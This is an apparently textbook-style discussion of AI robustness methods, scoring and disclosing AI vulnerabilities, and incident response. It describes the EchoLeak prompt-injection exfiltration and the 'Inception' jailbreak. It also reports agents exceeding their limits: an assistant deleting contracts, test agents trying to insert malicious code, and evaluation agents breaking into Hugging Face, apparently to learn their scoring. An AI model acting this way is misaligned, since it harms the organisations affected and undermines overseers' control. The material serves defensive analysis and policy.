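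Retraining a large language model is expensive for its provider, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a piece of knowledge or an ability from a finished model. *Unlearning* does this by adjusting the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers have recovered supposedly unlearned data. If a provider says that it has unlearned the company's mail, the company should ask for evidence from someone who tried to recover it, since the mail may still be recoverable even if it no longer appears in the model's ordinary output.

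### Training against an attacker

Adding last month's altered pages to the data protects System A mainly against last month's tricks. *Adversarial training* goes further by producing new attacks throughout training. In its standard form, it looks for the weights w that solve

minimise over w: the average of [ max over δ of loss(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training example, y is its correct label and δ is any change within a chosen limit. At each step, a program searches for the δ that does the most harm to the current model. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered example right. The program searches for new attacks as the weights change, so the model can't just learn to recognise a fixed set of them.

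Nasr and colleagues consider it decisive whether a model is trained on prepared attacks or on new ones generated during training. In their tests, the three models trained on prepared attacks failed almost completely. For image classifiers, only training that generates new attacks as it runs has produced meaningful resistance, and only to the kind of attack generated. A version of System A trained on slightly altered pixels may be no better at spotting a cropped logo.

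The search also makes the method slow. If the program takes ten steps to find each attack, and each step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, training takes about eleven times as long. More thorough searches take longer. System A takes in a page's address, text and layout, and the number of combinations an attacker could alter grows with each kind of input. Vassilev and colleagues warn that adversarial training may require too much computation to be practical for models that combine several kinds of input. They add that the extra kinds of input don't by themselves seem to make a model harder to fool.

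The repair also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. A supplier should therefore give two figures, one for unaltered pages and one for pages under a stated attack. Suppose one version of System A gets 97% of ordinary pages and 40% of attacked pages right, and another gets 94% and 65%. Which is better depends on how many attacks the company expects and what each kind of error costs, as in the company's earlier calculation. The company could easily reject a third version with 93% and 60%, because the second is more accurate on both kinds of page.

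### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a better search for adversarial inputs will fail, but *randomised smoothing* provides a narrow guarantee. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input can't alter the mix of noisy copies much, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

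The guarantee covers every change up to a distance of

R = σ/2 × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and p_B is the share that get the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, so 0.9 becomes about 1.28 and 0.1 becomes about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is

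R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker could alter one number by 0.64, or all 10,000 numbers by 0.0064 each, without changing the answer. The phisher in the linear example changed 10,000 numbers by 0.01 each, which is a distance of 1, so this guarantee wouldn't have covered him.

More noise doesn't necessarily increase the radius. If the developers doubled σ to 1, the classifier might give the same answer for only 70% of the copies and the other answer for 30%. The radius would then shrink to about 0.52. The method can't certify inputs whose copies produce no clear majority. It also needs many runs for each answer, because the developers can only estimate p_A and p_B from samples. One improvement uses a separate model to remove the noise before classifying the copies, so the developers can use an ordinary, accurate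 classifier.

The bigger problem for System A is that the guarantee covers the wrong changes. A phisher who replaces a bank's logo with its name in plain text makes a large change by this measure, but an employee might not care. Distance is even harder to define for System B's emails. A related method for language models changes the prompt at random several times and combines the answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this method needs several queries per prompt and may produce worse text.

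*Formal verification* can also give guarantees, by proving mathematically that no change to an input within a given limit alters a network's answer. Engineers also use mathematical proof to check some aircraft software. Researchers have extended the method from very small networks to larger ones, but it still requires too much computation and supports too few operations to work on the big models that companies use.

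### Filters

A filter is the easiest repair to install because it doesn't require changing the model. The company could put one in front of System B to look for planted instructions, and replace it without waiting for the provider. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, since they stop some unsophisticated attacks, and most planted instructions that researchers have found on the web were unsophisticated.

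A filter is usually another learned model, with the same weaknesses. Adding more filters didn't stop the attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Many of the texts that got through looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate mail.

False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose the company receives 50,000 emails a month, 10 of which contain planted instructions. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary mail will stop 9 attacks and about 500 harmless messages. Fewer than 2% of its warnings will be real, and the employee who checks them may soon stop reading carefully.

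### What the impossibility results rule out

Better filters and better training may reduce these failures, but several theoretical results suggest that they can't eliminate them. Vassilev and colleagues cite four that bear on the repairs above:

- **Unwanted behaviour.** Because some prompt can trigger any behaviour that a model has a chance of showing, training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to attack.
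- **Forbidden output.** A detector that is itself a model can't prevent every impermissible output.
- **Altered inputs.** Detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly, which is already a hard problem. A detector is therefore no shortcut for developers who can't make the classifier itself robust.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** No method can always recognise inputs from outside the training distribution if they overlap with those from inside it.

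Each result has limits. The claim about unwanted behaviour applies only if the behaviour has a probability above zero, which is hard to rule out for a model that can produce almost any text. As Vassilev and colleagues state it, the result also shows only that a suitable prompt exists. A stranger might need a long time to find that prompt, and it might be too long to fit in an email. The claim about forbidden output applies only to detectors that are models, not to a fixed rule in ordinary software, such as one that keeps System B from writing to unknown addresses. And two kinds of input that overlap in theory may rarely overlap in one company's traffic.

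Vassilev and colleagues still consider testing useful because it lets developers close off many lines of attack, which can make an attack harder than would-be attackers are willing or able to manage. At the success rates in the competition, an attacker needs about 12 attempts on average when the rate is 8.5% and 200 when it is 0.5%.

An attacker who can send emails automatically can make 200 attempts with almost no effort, but each attempt gives the company another chance to notice him. If its staff spot 2% of such emails, the risk of discovery is 22% after 12 attempts and 98% after 200.

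## Recording, scoring and disclosing flaws in models

Suppose a tester finds an email that makes System B send out the salary table, and the same email would probably work on other companies' assistants. Those companies would want to know, and the provider needs to know before criminals do. Security professionals have a standard process for disclosing flaws in ordinary software. It works well for some flaws in AI products but barely works for others.

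### How a software flaw gets a number

Suppose the company bought its faulty payroll page from a vendor with thousands of customers. The flaw would normally go through these steps:

1. **Type.** The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list that MITRE maintains, describes kinds of mistake. The payroll page has CWE-89, SQL injection.
2. **Private notice.** The tester tells the vendor and agrees to keep quiet for a time so that the vendor can prepare a fix.
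3. **Identifier.** The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly disclosed flaw in a product its own number. Many vendors have the authority to number flaws in their own products.
4. **Severity score.** The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the flaw from 0 to 10.
5. **Fix and publication.** The vendor releases a new version. The CVE entry lists the affected versions, and customers' scanning software compares them with what they have installed.

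The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under these rules, nobody may refuse to assign a CVE number to a flaw solely because the product uses AI. The CVE Program (2024) had already announced this principle at a workshop, for cloud products as well as AI.

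The rules also advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available. If the company itself wrote the program around System B's model, a flaw in that program would stay off the list, however serious. A flaw in the provider's model or in a component the company bought could still qualify.

CWE now has several entries for AI. As Cisco describes, the July 2024 release added one entry and revised another, and a third followed later that year:

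| Entry | Weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system handles adversarial changes to its input badly | A blurred logo gets a phishing page past System A |
| CWE-1426 | A program doesn't properly check what a generative model produces | System B runs a command from the model without checking it |
| CWE-1427 | A program builds prompts in a way that stops the model from telling users' input from developers' instructions | A planted instruction makes System B send out the salary table |

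CWE-1427, as reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, attributes the weakness to how the developer constructs the prompt. That description suits SQL injection better than prompt injection, since a developer can follow all the usual advice on constructing prompts and still produce a system with this weakness.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads an employee's mail and files much as System B does. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions phrased like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, Copilot put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically,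 which sent the information to the attacker without anyone clicking anything.

The attack exposed whatever Copilot could retrieve for that employee, including internal files and messages. It got past separate filters for planted instructions and links, and a list of approved websites.

Disclosure then went much as it would for the payroll page. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft reserved a CVE number on 9 April, installed a fix on its own servers in May and published the entry on 11 June, the day Aim released its research. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. Reddy and Gujral refer to "emergency patches", although about four months passed between the report and the fix.

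They don't describe the fix in detail, but they mention that Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's outside communications. Both changes block ways for data to leave, but neither would stop the model from following instructions in a stranger's email.

Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but the researchers only demonstrated it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot. A phishing email made Copilot find sensitive mail and hide it in a link, which the victim then had to click. Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it in July. Another information leak in Copilot received its own CVE number in August 2025, with a score of 8.2, according to *CVE-2025-53787* (2025), an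 entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute.

### Why EchoLeak has two scores

Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, which is critical. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which is only high. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), in a European vulnerability database, lists both sets of components:

| Component | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the network | Same |
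| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Account needed | None | None |
| Action by the user | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| **Score** | **9.3** | **7.5** |

CVSS version 3.1 turns each component into a number. The first four give the same exploitability for both:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

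For NVD, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.6, and the sum is 7.5. Microsoft's choices give an impact of 4.7, and a changed scope also multiplies the total by 1.08:

(3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3

Scope is "changed" when an attack on one component harms something that a different component controls. Whether this applies to EchoLeak depends on whether the analyst regards an employee's files as part of Copilot. That decision accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the scores, since Microsoft's other metric values would give 8.2 with an unchanged scope. The same question arises for System B because it is designed to access other systems.

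Analysts also had trouble classifying the type of weakness. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows EchoLeak in August 2025 under CWE-77, command injection. It is now under CWE-74, which covers injection in general. CWE-1427, the specific entry for prompt injection, already existed. Analysts may have avoided it because the mapping advice in CIRCL's copy of the CWE list (2024) suggests that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks may belong under other entries. A security team that searches for CWE-1427 will therefore miss EchoLeak, the best-known prompt injection flaw of 2025.

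### One jailbreak, many services

In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and vendors handle flaws, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a note numbered VU#667211 in CERT/CC's own series. The jailbreaks worked on several companies' services, and CERT/CC names Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek among them. In one, called "Inception", the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then adapts the scenario until the model behaves as if it had no restrictions.

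The first of two obstacles to a CVE entry for Inception is that it may not be a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" method of detection or mitigation should not normally count as one, and training a model to refuse is such a method. There is an exception for methods that are "fundamentally ineffective", and a persistent jailbreaker might argue that refusal training qualifies.

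*No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran, reports an early conclusion of the CVE Program's AI working group that would settle most cases. Prompt injections that only evade detection generally don't qualify for a CVE number, but those that lead to a conventional security failure, such as a leak of personal data, can. EchoLeak would get a number under this test, but Inception would not if all it produces is forbidden text.

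The second obstacle is deciding how many numbers to assign. Under the rules, flaws get separate numbers if a vendor can fix them independently, and share one if this is uncertain. Nobody can say in advance whether training a model to resist Inception will also stop the other jailbreak, so the two would share a number within each service. But products that don't share the vulnerable code should get separate numbers, so the three named services would need three entries for one technique, and every further model on which it works would need another.

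A third rule applies to System B. It covers products that are vulnerable because they rely on something from another product. Each insecure use gets its own number if there is a secure way to use the other product; otherwise, one number covers them all. Applying this rule to language models requires deciding whether they can be used securely, which is an open research question. Designs like CaMeL can keep a fooled model from sending out the salary table, so an assistant without such limits arguably has a flaw of its own. No design reliably keeps the model from writing a false delivery date, so that flaw seems to belong to the model's provider.

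NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that nearly all of these flaws should be attributed to the application side. When someone injects SQL, the database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed the text on. NVIDIA thinks the same is true when someone tricks a model, copies it or queries it about its training data. If a file runs malicious code while loading, the flaw is in the format or the loading software. A CVE entry for a model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs would only repeat what is true of all models and give nobody anything to fix.

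The AI working group presented a similar view to the CVE Board, which governs the programme. In its draft playbook for companies that release AI products, the group emphasises that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

This is good advice for leaks like EchoLeak, but NVIDIA's comparison with a database goes too far. Unlike a database, a learned model has no specification to check it against, and if every output counts as normal operation, no model could ever have a flaw. Some jailbreaks also seem specific to one product. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) names only ChatGPT and describes a jailbreak that relied on questions about a particular period in history. OpenAI could act on that report even if the general weakness remained.

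NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned models. The downloaded phishing classifier would be a good candidate for a CVE number if it contained the green-leaf backdoor. The harmful behaviour is reproducible, and a hash identifies the exact file, so other users could check whether they have it. The CVE Program's rules also allow numbers for products that someone has modified to be malicious.

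### Which version is affected

GitLab, which programmers use to store and review code, had a prompt injection flaw that exposed private discussions. GCVE's *CWE 1427* lists the affected releases as everything from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, and two later ranges that end at 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. A customer running version 17.7.1 can therefore tell that she has to update.

EchoLeak's entry has a hyphen in place of a version number. Microsoft changed Copilot on its own servers, and customers never had a version to look up. The entry has a tag for products offered only as hosted services, so readers can at least tell why there is nothing to install.

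The missing version makes automated tools less reliable. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that someone will exploit a listed flaw within the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, eighteen months after Microsoft's fix, it still gave EchoLeak a 7.2% chance, higher than for 94% of listed flaws. Presumably the system cannot account for a fix that is missing from its data.

A hosted model is harder still, because the provider may change it without notice. If the tester's email stops working on System B a week after the report, the provider may have fixed the flaw or replaced the model for some other reason, or the latest attempts may have failed by chance. The CVE Program's rules allow an entry to identify a product by dates as well as by version, so the tester should include the date of each trial in the report. A provider that keeps old versions for a while can then repeat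 the test on the right one.

### Scoring something that works 5% of the time

CVSS has no component for a success rate. The closest is attack complexity, which version 3.1 rates "low" if the attacker can expect repeatable success and "high" if success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control. A planted email that works 5% of the time fits both descriptions. It fits "high" because the attacker can't control whether a given attempt works, and "low" because 59 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

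Changing EchoLeak's attack complexity from low to high, with NVD's other components unchanged, lowers its score from 7.5 to 5.9, which is only medium. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's complexity as low, while GitLab rated the complexity of a broadly similar attack on its own product as high. Both may be right, since the products differ, but a reader can't tell from the scores whether either attack works every time or once in twenty.

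It would be better to score the damage and report the success rate next to it, with the number of trials, than to multiply the score by the rate. CVSS scores put flaws in order, but an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4, so 5% of 7.5 has no meaning. The tester's entry might read "7.5, successful in 10 of 200 attempts".

A label can also carry some of this information. CISA labels CVE entries by whether attackers could automate the attack. It marked EchoLeak "yes" and GitLab's flaw "no". Automation matters a great deal when an attack has a low success rate, because it lets an attacker make 59 attempts with nearly as little effort as one.

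OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, to score flaws in agents. An analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and rates ten factors that can make a flaw more dangerous in an agent. The calculation also includes a threat multiplier and a factor for existing mitigations. The security company Spektion describes the CVSS score as a floor to which the agent's features add.

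In this approach, the ten factors can make less difference when the starting score is high, as EchoLeak shows. Its CVE entry has only a CVSS version 3.1 score, so an analyst would first have to rescore it in version 4.0. NVD's choices correspond to 8.7 in that version, so the factors could add at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. Before any allowance for mitigations, an assistant that only answers questions and one that can send mail and delete files would both score between 8.7 and 10.

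Spektion also writes that AIVSS depends on a published CVE entry, which would exclude Inception. That seems too strict, because OWASP's worked examples score general risks, such as an agent's misuse of its tools, rather than flaws with CVE numbers. An analyst still needs a CVSS base score, which is awkward to assign to a jailbreak that neither discloses nor damages anything in the product itself.

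CERT/CC has drafted categories for describing agents without a single numeric score. A "copilot" works under close human oversight and can't run code, a "specialist" has considerable autonomy within one field, and a "prime mover" can direct other systems or change its own logic. System B would probably be a copilot if employees approve every message and a specialist if they don't. A manager can learn more about what to change from either label than from the difference between scores of 8.9 and 9.4.

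### Reports, legal protection and rewards

A researcher can study payroll software on her own computer, but to study a hosted model she has to attack the provider's service, which the terms of use often forbid. The provider could close her account or threaten to sue, so she may reasonably decide not to report any flaws she finds.

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind flaw reporting in software security. They want a standard form for flaw reports, with rules of conduct for researchers, so that providers can reproduce and sort the reports. They also want providers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and to offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. Finally, they propose shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it may affect. Without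 it, whoever discovered Inception would have had to find the right contact at every company with a vulnerable model, including companies whose models the discoverer had never tried.

Under a safe harbour, a provider can promise not to sue a tester, but that promise doesn't bind prosecutors or another company whose data a test happens to expose. The tester of System B should therefore use invented salaries.

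Timely disclosure also requires the provider to reply. In 2025, researchers found that a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent leak data from a connected mailbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts that OpenAI received the report in June and fixed the flaw in early August, but did not acknowledge the fix until September. An outsider who tried the attack between the fix and the acknowledgement would have seen it fail without knowing whether the flaw had been permanently fixed.

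*Bug bounties*, which pay researchers for reporting flaws, already bring in reports of prompt injection. A researcher reported GitLab's flaw through its bounty programme. A bounty for model behaviour needs a stricter definition of success, because a company that paid for every prompt that got a forbidden answer would soon be paying for rewordings of the same prompt. In May 2025 Anthropic therefore offered up to $25,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, one that consistently gets past its safeguards across many questions. This rewards the most serious finds but pays nothing for an attack that works 5% of the time on one question.

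### A separate register or a larger CVE list

Flaws like Inception are the main argument for a separate AI register. It could have one entry per technique, listing the models tested, the dates, the success rates and the known rewordings. It could also include failures without an attacker, such as System B's deletion of contracts, which the CVE Program's definition excludes because nobody exploited anything. According to Rootshell's *Modernizing Vulnerability Sharing for AI Threats* (2026), in January the security company Palo Alto Networks proposed a framework for sharing AI vulnerabilities, along with a centre where organisations could exchange information about them.

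The CVE Program also has little capacity to spare. At a forum in July, participants told the CVE Program (2026) that their workloads had risen sharply because AI tools now find so many flaws in ordinary software. They complained of duplicates, false alarms and reports of flaws that the tools had made up. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a planned trial in which leading AI companies would assign CVE numbers to the flaws their systems discover, few of which are flaws in AI systems. Thousands of jailbreak reports would compete with these for the same people's attention.

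Security teams, however, already have software that reads CVE entries, and the CVE programme has procedures for disputes and for vendors who don't respond. Many AI flaws fit the programme without any change to it. For example, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a 2026 entry for a set of Amazon agent tools in which a crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves code. The entry lists the affected versions and the version users should install (0.8.5 or later). If the flaw were recorded only in an AI register, the teams that most needed the update might not see the entry.

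New vulnerability databases can complement the CVE list. The European Union's database is built around CVE numbers, and Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that speakers at two conferences this year rejected fears of fragmentation. An AI register could also use CVE numbers and link to a CVE entry wherever one exists.

The case is stronger for using both CVE entries, for flaws in a named product that lead to a security failure someone can fix, and a shared register, for techniques that work across models. Two CERT/CC notes already describe some of these techniques, but they are too few to serve as a register. The entries would need to stay private for a period before publication, as with software, because an attacker can copy a working jailbreak by pasting it, which is easier than copying most exploits.

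For the tester's email, this would mean two reports. If the company bought System B's mail program from a vendor, the first should go to that vendor and describe the program's ability to send payroll data to strangers. The vendor can remove that ability, and the flaw deserves a CVE number. The second should go to the model's provider and include the email, the dates and the number of successes. The provider should pass it on to other providers whose models might also follow the email's instructions.

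## Responding to incidents, with or without an attacker

The tester who wrote the salary email used invented salaries, so the company only had a flaw to report. If a stranger sends a similar email first and real salaries leave the company, it has an incident to deal with. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, give NIST's general advice for such cases, which security teams usually call SP 800-61r3. (Alex Nelson of NIST is not the Nelson who ran the spam-filter experiments.)

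They take their definition of a *cybersecurity incident* from a US law of 2014. An event counts if it meets either of these conditions:

- It actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, "without lawful authority".
- It breaks a law, security policy, security procedure or acceptable-use policy, or imminently threatens to.

The salary email clearly meets the first condition. The definition doesn't mention an attacker, although all seven examples that follow it do. The forty contracts that System B deleted while tidying a folder are a borderline case. The company lost the use of the files, but it had given System B the right to delete them, so it is debatable whether the deletion was "without lawful authority". The second condition is easier to apply. If the company's security policy forbids deleting signed contracts without an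 employee's approval, the deletion violated the policy and counts as an incident. By writing such a policy, the company can decide in advance that its incident team will handle these events.

### What carries over to System B

The 2012 edition of SP 800-61 described incident response as a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were rare and recovery usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 edition spreads the work over the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. For the salary email, they might look like this:

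| Function | Purpose | Example for System B |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policy and authority | Decide who may switch System B off |
| Identify | Know the assets and risks | List the mailboxes, folders and accounts it can use |
| Protect | Apply safeguards | Restrict its access to the payroll folder |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | Notice that salaries went to an unknown address |
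| Respond | Act on the incident | Establish which messages went out and whom they affect |
| Recover | Restore what the incident damaged | Check System B before employees use it again |

Little of this depends on how System B works. Managers still need the authority to shut down an important service, and lawyers still have to work out whom the company must notify. The payroll manager owns the data and so knows best what harm the leak could do. Nelson and colleagues also want contracts to state which tasks fall to outside suppliers. A supplier may notice an attack before its customers do because it can compare events across all of them. System B's provider, for example, might see the same planted email at ten companies.

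Only part of the advice on recovery applies here. The company can restore the contracts from a backup after checking that the backup is sound. It can't make the salaries secret again, but this is true of any leak. However, Nelson and colleagues also tell organisations to remedy the root cause before they put a system back into use. In System B, the root cause is a model that the company can't patch, so it can only reduce the harm a mistake causes and decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

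### What the usual response misses

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the report's warning that response cycles for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when teams apply them to AI. Robert Saul, a speaker who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, went further, writing in his abstract that each phase of response requires rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an agent (NIST, 2026). His claim seems too strong for roles and backups, but the workshop did identify some difficulties that a conventional plan would not solve.

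Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions. Suppose the company's team suspects that a certain email caused the leak and feeds it to System B ten more times. If the email rarely causes a leak, probably none of the ten runs will produce one, and the team could wrongly clear it. Even if one did, the team would learn that the email can cause a leak but still wouldn't know whether it caused the original one.

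The team therefore needs a record of the original run, including the prompt, the output and every tool call. That record would contain the salary table, so the company would have another copy of confidential data to protect. MeriTalk reports that participants saw this tension between keeping evidence and protecting its contents. Some of the evidence may also belong to the model's provider. Participants wanted contracts that give customers notice of incidents, audit rights and access to evidence.

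Ordinary monitoring covers networks, computers and accounts, and ExecutiveGov writes that it may miss prompt injection, unauthorised actions by agents and changes in a model's behaviour. For example, if the provider updates the model and System B starts to quote internal notes in its replies to customers, the logs will show a permitted account sending permitted messages, so someone has to read the messages to notice the change.

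The extent of an incident is also harder to establish. Staff can often limit the damage from an infected laptop by taking it off the network. System B acts through the mail system, the file store and whatever else the company has connected, so isolating one machine may not stop it. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) says that existing frameworks such as SP 800-61 don't adequately deal with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. It warns that an organisation may suspend much more than it needs to if it can't tell how far an incident has spread.

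NIST plans to update SP 800-61. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. It has set no deadline for either.

### Control incidents

One kind of unintended action already has its own guidance. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The National Law Review summarises the agencies' definition of a *control incident*, which has three conditions:

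1. One or more agents take significant actions.
2. The actions are *uninstructed*, meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take them.
3. The actions compromise a policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or ensure human oversight.

A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

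The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The AI system doesn't have to attack a computer to cause a control incident. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of machinery.

Earlier official definitions mostly treated AI as a target. One from a CISA exercise, quoted by SecurityWeek, covered events that endanger an AI system, other systems it enables or the information stored on them. The May workshop slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) also list AI as a "deceiver", for instance when it helps an attacker write better phishing messages. NIST's January 2026 request for information on agent security was broader and grouped harmful actions that involve no hostile input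 with prompt injection and poisoned models, whereas the October definition separates them.

A control incident can also be much less serious than a "loss of control", because the October definition requires a significant action but no particular harm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results.

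This matters for tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose maintainer refused it. The institute found no resulting harm, but the attempt would probably count as a control incident and not a near-miss, because the agent had already acted outside its task. (The rate does not apply to ordinary products, since the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.)

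Deleting the contracts fits the definition fairly well. Nobody told System B to delete anything, and it exceeded the limit implied by "tidy this folder". The company has to judge whether deleting forty contracts is "significant". However, the agencies wrote mainly for developers and evaluators of highly capable agents, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA's emphasis on agents that are not yet public. The practices may also apply to companies that only use agents, so the company can still borrow the definition.

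Because nobody directed the action, investigators also have to explain why the agent took it. The agencies want organisations to keep the model's weights and a record of actions the system rejected, and to have people verify the key facts. If the incident occurs during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later. Restoring a conventional server from a backup doesn't carry this risk because it involves no training.

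### Classifying three cases

Suppose an employee asks System B to summarise a supplier's contract that nobody has tampered with. The summary gives the notice period as 30 days instead of 90. The company cancels too late and has to pay $40,000 for another year.

The third case in the table is a real incident from July 2026, in which agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The agents were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to have no internet access. The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source.

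| | Salary email | Faulty summary | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did an adversary direct it?** | Yes | No | No |
| **Role of the AI system** | Target, then the means of the leak | Source | Source |
| **Cybersecurity incident?** | Yes | Probably not | Yes, at Hugging Face |
| **Control incident?** | No, because an adversary directed it | No, because System B exceeded no limit | Yes, at OpenAI |
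| **NIST guidance** | SP 800-61r3, later Part A | Possibly Part B | SP 800-61r3 for the victim, October practices for OpenAI |

The faulty summary fits neither definition because System B did what the employee asked, though badly, and the contract itself remained correct and available. If hidden text from a stranger had caused the same error, it would have been a cybersecurity incident. NIST's attack taxonomy makes the same distinction. Until Part B exists, the company needs its own category for errors like this.

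The intrusion at Hugging Face has two classifications because two organisations had to respond to it. Hugging Face had an intruder in its systems, which meets the first condition for a cybersecurity incident whether the intruder is a person or a program. OpenAI had agents acting outside their task. The National Law Review notes that the two kinds of incident can overlap. The second classification was not possible until OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

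Accounts of the agents' aim differ. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which relays other outlets' reporting, says they were looking for solutions to problems they had failed to solve. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the case and concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. The classification is the same either way, because neither OpenAI nor an adversary had told them to attack Hugging Face.

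### The dispute over victims and injected agents

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, criticises the practices for serving agent developers and neglecting everyone else. Mitiga sells incident response for cloud services, so it stands to gain if more companies prepare for such incidents. The article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations it lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The article also objects that the definition excludes an agent acting on a planted instruction or a backdoor.

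The agencies' documents partly answer this. The October practices ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. Victims can also use SP 800-61r3, which NIST wrote for most organisations. A company whose assistant obeys a stranger's email can use it too, so it still has guidance even though one document excludes prompt-injected agents.

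The Mitiga executive's point about evidence is better supported. According to the article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. If one of them hears about an intrusion after 84 days, it has six days left to save its earliest records, and after four months those records are gone. Until an organisation knows about an incident, it can't set aside the relevant logs as SP 800-61r3 tells it to.

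Another problem with "uninstructed" is that investigators may not know the cause when they have to choose a category. An article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, makes this point. According to Lebanon24's summary, responders start with an account, its permissions and a list of actions, but often don't know the agent's intent.

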